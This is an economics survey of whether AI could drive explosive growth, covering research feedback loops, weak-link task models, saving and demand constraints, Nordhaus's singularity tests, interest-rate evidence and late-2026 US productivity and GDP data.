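If research effort stayed 32% higher permanently, matching the rise in GDP in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger. The gain by 2030 is only 0.6% because the full gain takes decades and most of the increase in effort comes near the end of the period.

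The model also leaves out the loops that matter most in Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition. Korinek and colleagues set the amount of AI improvement in advance, including any gains from AI improving itself. Under the explosion condition, automating all office and professional work (62% of all work) in production and general research would give a total of 0.96, just short of the required 1, and automating even a little chip research as well would take it over. The scenarios are therefore weak evidence against a research-driven explosion, and the two papers, which share Anton Korinek as an author, do not contradict each other.

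### What AI companies reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers were each producing about eight times as much code as in 2024, although The Decoder notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear. The State of AI reports that, in an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

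These figures are compatible. If writing code were half of the work and became eight times faster, research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast, because staff would still have to choose what to work on and wait for experiments to finish.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude did not necessarily do all of the work it led. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people spent all their time on the rest, research would go about 35% faster.

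A gain of that size would be hard to see in the pace of progress. With β for software at 1, research effort has to double every year for software efficiency to double every year. A 35% increase would cover about five months of that growth in effort. The speed of the rise is more striking than the level, because at 90% the same calculation makes research ten times as fast.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

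Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis the following month. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI was helping to design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find errors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

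The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully because they give different reasons for some of the same progress. Part of the difference may be in what they measure. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth. A company can release models more often without improving its best one any faster. The October report is better evidence than an executive's assessment in an interview because it included a measurement of the pace of progress.

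All these figures are about developing AI models. None of them measures how much chip research AI is doing, even though Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating a given share of chip research adds five times as much to the feedback loop as automating the same share of software research.

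## What could hold growth down after most work is automated

Some essential work may still need people, no matter how many AI workers and researchers an economy can run. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is over how much that work would limit the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti have made the most detailed attempt to measure this limit. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, and firms use a person or a machine for each, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones that improve slowly become weak links that limit total output.

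### Speeding up nine-tenths of the work

Suppose that nine-tenths of all tasks become ten times as productive and the other tenth don't improve. If workers stay in the tasks they do now, output rises by a factor of

(0.9 × 10^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.1)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(0.09 + 0.1), or 5.3. If workers can move, the improved tasks need fewer people and the rest can help with the others. The factor is then

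(0.9 × 10^(σ−1) + 0.1)^(1/(σ−1))

which is 6.8 at σ = 0.5. About a quarter of all workers now do the tasks that have not improved, up from a tenth.

| Rise in output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks ten times as productive, workers stay put | 2.6-fold | 5.3-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Tasks ten times as productive, workers move | 6.2-fold | 6.8-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Tasks almost free, workers stay put | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | No practical limit |
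| Tasks almost free, workers move | 27-fold | 100-fold | No practical limit |

σ has little effect for a tenfold improvement as long as workers can move, but a large effect once machines do the nine-tenths of the work for almost nothing. Workers' ability to move matters most when σ is low, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so a real economy would probably start near the "stay put" figures and take years to approach the figures for workers who can move.

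### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to machines improving faster than people. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first and gains later as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If a job costs $100 either way on the day of the switch, then after twenty years at that pace the machine does it for about half of what a worker would cost.

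They then calculate what would have happened if firms had kept improving the machines they used in 1950 but had not automated any more tasks. US private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023, with TFP rising by about 12% instead of multiplying by 2.4. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become extremely cheap, but the work still done by hand would have limited growth.

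This calculation requires figures for how much work machines had taken over at each date, which nobody had recorded. Jones and Tonetti got them from Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and summarises them. They had it list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and then estimate how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade. For private business, the average estimate rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

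Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and the 87% depends heavily on it. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their yearly advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the model would no longer give a meaningful figure for the lost growth. The loss also depends on σ. It is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, and a loss above 100% would mean that TFP had fallen. As recently as February 2026, the two economists put automation's share of past growth at around half, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave. The general conclusion that growth has depended on giving machines new kinds of work, and not just on better machines for the old kinds, is much safer than the 87% figure.

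### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model twice, with machines improving faster in one run than in the other.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even then, the explosion takes forty years, because the tasks not yet automated are weak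 links that hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, and would have reached about 5% by now. American incomes have grown much more slowly. The simulation shows what would happen if AI made the whole economy behave like the computer industry, which AI has not done so far.

Jones and Tonetti also compare cases where machines can eventually do every task with cases where they can't. Their examples of work that people will probably still do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the slower simulation, this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years.

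The model's long-run behaviour depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly the whole loop feeds on itself. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Φ is about 2 in the computer simulation and 0.95 in the slower one. With the population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19%, so even the cautious simulation is heading for very fast growth, only extremely slowly. That figure is also fragile. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and if the population stopped growing it would be zero.

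Jones similarly concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth could accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In the published version, Jones describes two futures for the next 25 to 30 years, one with much faster growth and one of business as usual, and expects something in between. According to a Chinese translation by 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI removed almost all the weak links. The translation also notes that Jones finished the essay before Anthropic approached him and has been a paid employee there since the end of June.

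### Is past automation a good guide to AI?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey accepts the model as a way of measuring past growth but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, and an economist could have written down all of its parts ten years ago.

Coey's most important suggestion is to treat AI workers as a third input, alongside machines and people, whose number grows as companies invest in them. Slow growth in human labour is the main limit on economic growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, and AI workers could remove that limit directly. In their model, machines take over tasks one at a time, each when its own cost falls far enough. A general AI system might take over thousands of tasks within a few years, because one improvement helps with all of them. The industry data end between 2017 and 2023,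 too early to show whether this is happening.

Companies can also aim their research at weak links, whereas in the model every new idea improves all tasks in fixed proportions. In the earlier example at σ = 0.5, the tenth of tasks that don't improve take 53% of all spending if workers don't switch tasks, so anyone who found a way to speed them up would profit greatly. But this incentive doesn't guarantee success. Health care and education have taken a growing share of spending in rich countries for decades, and they still improve far more slowly than computers.

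The model also leaves out the loop in which AI improves AI, because it has only one kind of idea. Coey adds that AI may make ideas easier to find by helping scientists combine earlier work. He also says that people and AI often do a task together instead of one replacing the other. If so, better AI would speed up the weak links even while people still worked on them. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building models that include them.

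Businesses can also get round a weak link by reorganising the work. Lift manufacturers, for example, added buttons for passengers to press instead of building a robot to do the operator's job. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for new ways of doing an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to ploughing with an ox and then a tractor, but the list of tasks never changes and every task stays essential. The model therefore probably overstates how long weak links last, though reorganising a hospital or a school takes much longer than adding buttons to a lift.

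The value of σ is as uncertain as anything else in the model. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms can replace labour with capital by automating more tasks as well as by changing how much of each task they use. They also give a rough formula for the strength of the loop:

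Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. With x at 1.7%, Φ is about 1.0 at σ = 0.3, 1.3 at σ = 0.5 and 2.1 at σ = 0.7. So with σ at the top of the range and nothing else changed, the model would imply an eventual explosion about as strong as in the computer simulation, even if AI did not speed up automation.

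Critics of explosive growth make a similar complaint about the models that predict it. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* warns that economists choose simplifications that do little harm in the setting a model was built to explain but may determine its results elsewhere. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the explosion follows trivially from a knife-edge assumption. If a 1% increase in all accumulable inputs raises output by slightly less than 1%, growth eventually slows, but if it raises output by slightly more, output accelerates towards infinity.

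A small difference in how much extra machines add to output may decide whether growth lasts for ever, but it does not decide whether growth is very fast for a generation. If 1% more machines raised output by only 0.95% in the economy of self-copying machines that grew by 15% a year, the economy would still be growing by 9% a year after the number of machines had risen a thousandfold.

### What double-digit growth would require

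The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, but they still think double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they dispute three forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, though two doublings in the decade would require only about 15% a year.

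They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, and Moll and Imas have bet money that growth will stay well below the higher forecasts. They advise thinking about how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Growth of just 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in that time. Growth of 16.6% would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

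Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows an explosion. They argue that it needs five things to be true at once:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things that AI and machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

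Speed is the assumption most open to doubt. Federal Reserve staff found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026, and that its effect on national productivity was still small. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Imas and several co-authors distinguish between AI's ability to do individual tasks well and its ability to coordinate work within a firm, both of which it needs. AI might do individual tasks well for years before it can coordinate a firm's work.

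Optimists can reply that AI use is spreading rapidly, as Carollo and colleagues also report, and that new companies can build their work around AI without waiting for old ones to change. Slow adoption would also only delay the gains, but a long delay would be enough to prevent double-digit growth. The sevenfold rise in output from automating all office work would add 21% a year if it took ten years, but only 4% if it took fifty, as electricity did.

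Explosive growth doesn't strictly require an explosion in research. AI workers or self-copying machines could multiply fast enough to cause double-digit growth even if technology stopped improving. So Moll and Imas's five assumptions don't all have to hold, but the one about automation becomes more demanding, because the AI workers or machines would have to do almost everything.

Cyberattacks would probably have to be both severe and frequent to hold growth down. In an economy growing by 30% a year, an attack that destroyed a tenth of output would set it back by about five months. If that happened every year, growth would fall to 17%. The danger is still greater than the size of any one target suggests. Jones points out that when every link in a chain is essential, breaking one can be very damaging, and gives the hacking of the financial system as an example. Weak links could therefore make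 the risks of AI arrive sooner, as well as delaying its benefits.

### Why AI differs from a million extra workers

People often compare AI with a sudden influc of workers, as in Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI workers and new people, and their list of assumptions shows why it fails. A million new people could between them do every kind of job, including caring for patients and repairing roofs, while a million AI workers can do only the tasks that AI has mastered. As more of that work gets done, each additional AI worker adds less. New people would also spend their wages on meals, homes and haircuts, whereas an AI worker adds to spending only if its owner spends or invests what it earns.

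The difference shrinks as AI learns to do more, and its scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fast. Companies can also add far more than a million AI workers, but extra workers make up for a narrow range of skills only when σ is high. The comparison will therefore stay misleading until robots can do physical work too.

### Work that people keep by preference or by law

People may want a human to do some jobs even if a machine could do them equally well. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a person's involvement, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that this sector could plausibly be what stays scarce. Live music, teaching small children and some kinds of care are likely examples.

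Suppose half of all spending goes on services provided by people, and the output of those services doesn't grow. For the whole economy to grow by 10% a year, everything else has to grow by 21%. For 30% growth, everything else has to grow by 69%. If these services take only a fifth of spending, 39% growth in everything else is enough for 30% overall. The share spent on them might well rise as machine-made goods become cheaper relative to human attention.

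Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless consider this one of the weaker objections to explosive growth. One reason to agree is that people who lose other jobs can move into human services, so the output of those services can still grow. Another is that a preference matters only if people will pay for it. Many customers like talking to a bank clerk, for example, but most of them use the app.

Laws that reserve work for people would have a similar effect. Governments already allow only licensed people to practise medicine or fly airliners. If the law reserved a tenth of all tasks for people, and machines did the rest for almost nothing, output at σ = 0.5 could still rise a hundredfold once workers had moved into the reserved tasks. So a few protected professions would not prevent a long period of very fast growth. Rules that slowed automation everywhere could prevent it by spreading the same gain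 over many more decades.

Protective laws might also be harder to repeal than they are now. In that example, everyone who still had a job would be doing reserved work, and their wages would depend on keeping the law. But consumers would spend nearly all their money on the reserved tasks, so they would have a strong reason to want those tasks to cost less. It is hard to predict which side would win, and countries might well choose differently.

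### Who would buy the output?

Most studies of AI and growth examine how much more the economy could produce. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that few examine what the extra production would be for. Growth depends on meeting people's needs and wants, so a technology that makes existing products more cheaply may add less to growth than one that solves new problems.

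A common version of the worry is that workers who lose their jobs to machines cannot buy what the machines make. Total income would still be sufficient, because everything the economy sells becomes somebody's income, but its distribution would change. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, if output without AI is 100, workers earn 60 without AI and 59 with it, while everyone else's income rises from 40 to 73. Workers as a group could buy almost as much as they could without AI, but practically all the extra output would have to go to the owners of capital or into new investment.

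Rich people usually spend a smaller part of their income than poor people do, so owners might not spend all their gains. If they didn't invest the rest either, firms couldn't sell everything they made and would cut production. Governments could respond by taxing some of the gains and giving the money to people who would spend it, and central banks could cut interest rates to encourage investment.

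Investment can also replace consumer spending for a long time. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, factories sell mainly to other factories, which buy steel, machinery and buildings to expand, so growth doesn't require households to buy more each year. But investors will not pay for factories that build factories unless they expect somebody to want the final product eventually, and those who doubt this will stop early. Weak demand is therefore more likely to end a boom because investors lose confidence than because consumers lack income.

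### Who would pay for the machines?

An economy can build more machines only if people save part of what it produces. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending on data centres, chips and power for AI will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took at the time. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that explosive growth would require people to save and invest far more, 20–40% of all output, much of it in AI workers.

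The rest of the economy, including workers' savings, currently helps pay for AI. Automation could reduce this funding by lowering wages. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough from their own income to pay for further automation without money from workers.

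Suppose output is 100. Workers receive 60 and save 10% of it, or 6, while owners receive 40 and save 35% of it, or 14. If continuing to automate costs 20 a year, automation still depends on workers' savings. Breakaway comes when owners receive more than about 57, because their savings alone can then pay the 20.

Edhan and Hellman find that automation can bring breakaway closer even while it reduces output. If output fell to 98 but the owners' share rose to 60%, the owners would save nearly 21 instead of 14. Automation could then continue because it moved income towards people who save more of it.

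If workers save a larger share of their income than owners do, total saving falls when automation shifts income from workers to owners. For example, if workers save 25% of their income and owners save 15%, total saving is 21% of output when workers receive 60% of output, but only 17% when they receive 20%. Edhan and Hellman cite a 2012 paper by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which automation lowers later investment by reducing what workers can save.

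Edhan and Hellman keep each group's saving rate fixed, which is a serious limitation over a period in which incomes might multiply. They contrast this with a 2026 model by Caballero in which saving depends on wealth. In that model, as income shifts towards capital, changes in wealth and asset prices affect how much people save, and the economy can reach a self-sustaining state with much more capital. Whether automation pays for itself therefore depends partly on how owners respond to becoming much richer.

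Economists' textbook model of saving shows how much this response could matter. In an economy of self-copying machines, growth in the long run is

growth = (r − ρ) / θ

where r is the return on investment, ρ is people's impatience and θ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a large increase later. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to go without now, and a high θ makes this effect stronger. If each machine produces one unit a year and one in twenty wears out, r is 95%. The table sets ρ at 2%.

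| θ | Share of output saved | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 93% |
| 2 | 52% | 47% |
| 4 | 28% | 23% |
| 10 | 14% | 9% |

Growth ranges from 9% to 93% a year, even though the machines are identical in every row. Economists often use values of θ between 1 and 4, but their evidence comes from people whose incomes grow by a few per cent a year. Nobody has observed how much people save when they expect to be twice as rich in two years.

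## Evidence that would tell the possibilities apart

Cheap energy, self-building factories, AI workers and automated research would each change prices, incomes and investment in a different order. Total output usually changes late, so people who watch only GDP will be slow to learn what is happening.

| Technology | What should change first | What should follow | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
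| A cheap input, such as fusion power | Its price falls | Output rises once, and the input takes a smaller share of spending | Solar power is far cheaper, with no visible effect on growth |
| Factories that build factories | The stock of robots doubles in less and less time, and machinery gets cheaper | Construction, mining and energy use surge | Humanoid robot production is rising fast from a tiny base, but people still build the robots |
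| AI workers | The labour share falls, while investment and the return on capital both rise | Output per hour rises, then total output | The labour share is at a record low and investment is booming, but productivity growth is ordinary |
| Automated research | Technology improves faster, starting with software and chips | TFP growth rises in other industries | AI companies report much faster coding, but TFP growth is ordinary |

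A combination of signs would be stronger evidence of AI workers than any single sign. An ordinary investment boom lowers the return on capital, but AI workers could let companies keep investing without lowering it.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus turned this kind of reasoning into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his model, growth accelerates only if computers and software can easily replace other inputs, above all labour (σ above 1).

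In one simulation, Nordhaus keeps the number of workers constant, improves capital by 10% a year and sets σ at 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages soar too, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, so a falling labour share need not mean falling pay.

He then checked American data for six signs that the economy was on such a path.

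| Test | Result | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Is σ between capital and labour above 1? | Ambiguous | Estimates are too close to 1 to tell |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Negative | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Positive | It had risen by nearly half a point a year since 2000 |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
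| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Positive | Software and other intellectual property had grown, but the share of computers had recently fallen |
| Are statisticians missing a surge in productivity? | Negative | Industries that use computers showed no broad surge either |

Even the two positive results imply that the singularity is about a century away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. If that share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would pass 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years.

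Nine more years of data have hardly changed that date. If all output not paid to workers counts as capital's share, that share is now 47.3% in American business outside farming. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096. But this projection is a poor test for acceleration because it assumes a constant pace.

### The 2026 update

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds nine. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. For example, in an economy of self-copying machines that keep improving, each machine produces more every year, so capital falls relative to output.

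One of the new measures is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. A figure of 100% would mean that machines were making the product, the parts, the materials and the machines themselves without human labour. This is the closest official statistic to a measure of closure. For electronics, the figure is flat or slightly falling.

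On 1 July 2026 the lab rated the evidence for a transformation as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software compared with research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; total energy use; both supply-chain measures |
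| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", which seems right. Six of the twelve indicators are above neutral, when chance alone would put about two or three there. But the indicators overlap, and the method makes high ratings easier to reach. The lab asks whether each indicator is unusually high compared with its trend level in 2010, so one that has only continued an old upward trend can count as strong evidence. Both of the strong indicators have only continued upward trends that began long before generative AI. The measures of output and productivity, which explosive growth would eventually have to raise, are all neutral.

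### What interest rates can show

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Turning round the textbook saving formula gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is expected growth in income per person, and, as before, ρ is impatience and θ is the preference for steady consumption. If ρ is 2% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 4%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 32%.

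The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have used this argument to ask whether investors expect transformative AI. They also found, in data from many countries, that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Bond prices are attractive evidence because investors who misjudge them lose money. If AI were about to make everyone rich and most investors had not noticed, those who had could profit by betting on higher rates.

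Investors may think explosive growth is possible without thinking it likely. Suppose income will either rise tenfold over the next ten years or grow by 2% a year. With θ at 1, the same model gives these increases in the interest rate on a ten-year bond.

| Chance of a tenfold rise in income | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 5.8 points |
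| Certain | 21 points |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab measures real interest rates using ten-year US government bonds that compensate for inflation. In July it found that these rates were elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. This is good evidence that bond investors do not think explosive growth is likely within ten years, but it is no evidence against a 10% chance, because many ordinary factors can move real rates by a percentage point.

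Several of those things were happening at once in late 2026. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, and that strong growth gave the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates. Companies were also investing heavily in data centres, which pushes rates up even if the data centres turn out to be a mistake.

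Even in calmer times, interest rates would be hard to interpret for two more reasons. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that people who expect AI to kill everyone also have no reason to save, so high rates could mean that people expect disaster rather than wealth. And people who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down just as growth was about to rise. Still, a jump of five percentage points or more, with no matching rise in government borrowing, would be hard to explain without AI.

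### The American economy in late 2026

The latest figures look spectacular for a single quarter and normal for the year.

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, third quarter of 2026 | +4.3% at an annual rate | +2.2% in the second quarter |
| Business output per hour, third quarter | +4.9% at an annual rate | Highest since the third quarter of 2020 |
| Business output per hour, over a year | +2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
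| Manufacturing output per hour, over a year | −0.1% | 2.0% a year since 1987 |
| Hours worked in business, over a year | +0.2% | Output rose 2.6% |
| Labour share in business | 52.7% | Lowest since records began in 1947 |

The GDP figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and the rest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). "Business" here excludes farms. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so it exaggerates brief changes. Revisions are also large. A month earlier, estimated growth was 3.4% for GDP and 3.6% for output per hour.

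Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the twelve years before. Carollo and colleagues think most of this improvement predates generative AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compared productivity growth across industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the gap existed before generative AI and has been fairly steady.

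The record low in the labour share is more interesting. But a falling share is weaker evidence that companies are adopting AI agents than Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) claims in calling it the "surefire" marker. The share has been falling since around 2000, and Nordhaus already warned that nobody understood why. Profits can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition. The pace of the decline is more informative than the level. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy-wide share falls by 15 points by the start of 2030, many times faster than it has been falling.

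Employment has changed little overall. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) finds only modest differences between jobs that AI can affect and jobs it can't. The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of the lab's sample. Their employment has done noticeably worse in the jobs most exposed to AI. This pattern appears where people use AI to automate tasks but not where they use it to help with them, as we would expect if AI were displacing workers. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers. That decline had no strong link to whether their employers used AI, so something else may be reducing the hiring of young people.

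### How data centres raise GDP

Investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, by the first official estimate, and software investment rose by 9.6%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) adds that home building fell as data centres squeezed it out. Spending on AI equipment and buildings contributed 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September, according to a Business Today report cited alongside EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That would be more than half of the growth in an ordinary year. Spending is likely to keep rising, since Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of about $1.3 trillion a year.

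None of this requires AI to make anyone more productive. GDP counts a data centre when companies build it, even if nobody ever does useful work with it. Statisticians subtract imports, so a $1 billion data centre with $600 million of foreign chips adds $400 million to GDP.

The contribution of data-centre spending to growth also depends on how fast that spending is rising, not on its level. In the next table, the rest of the economy starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year. Data-centre spending, half of which goes on imports, doubles twice, levels off and then halves.

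| Year | Data-centre spending | GDP | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100.5 | |
| 1 | 2 | 103.0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 106.0 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 108.1 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 109.2 | 1.0% |

Growth drops by a third in year 3 even though companies are spending as much as before. An investment boom can therefore look like the start of an acceleration and then reverse, with no change in what AI can do.

Output per hour should be a better guide, but a boom can distort that too. Suppose that, of 100 workers, 90 produce one unit an hour each and 10 produce three. If two people move from the first group to the second, average output rises from 1.20 to 1.24, or 3.3%, although nobody has become better at their job. Some of the third quarter's jump may have come from this kind of shift towards software and computing. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the industries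 most exposed to AI than in others, which a construction boom would explain less easily.

### What GDP could miss

The opposite error, missing a real transformation, is also possible. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics.

One practical problem is that American national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to estimate its effects indirectly (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*). Statisticians often work out the output of a service from the revenue it earns. If an AI accountant does the same work for a tenth of the price and statisticians do not fully adjust for the lower price, they will record a fall in output. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado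 and colleagues, 2026) identifies cloud computing as another source of error, because it blurs the line between investing in computers and buying a service. The paper proposes tracking two other figures, the share of income that goes to owners of AI capital and how fast the cost of renting that capital falls.

Nordhaus pointed out that if computers were making other industries more productive, those industries would be producing more cars, meals and flights with the same workers, and ordinary statistics would record the increase. Only gains that go straight to consumers can go unrecorded. A free AI tutor or doctor could be an important example, since people might get far better advice while GDP fell by the amount they used to pay for it.

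GDP also weights each product's growth by its share of spending. If a product's output doubles in a year, that adds about ten percentage points to GDP growth when the product accounts for 10% of spending, but only one point when it accounts for 1%. An industrial explosion would therefore be much easier to see in tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and numbers of robots than in GDP.

### What forecasters expect

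Karger and colleagues asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public about AI's effect on the American economy. Respondents forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050. They then repeated the forecasts for three scenarios of how capable AI might be by 2030, and estimated the probability of each scenario.

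In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all programming jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, robots can help in any home or factory, and AI researchers do years of work in months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

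| | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Median growth forecast in every group | 2.5% a year |
| Typical official and private forecasts | 2.0% in the medium run, 1.7% in the long run |
| Experts' forecast if AI progress is rapid | About 4% |
| Economists' forecast if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work by 2050 if progress is rapid | 55%, down from 62% |

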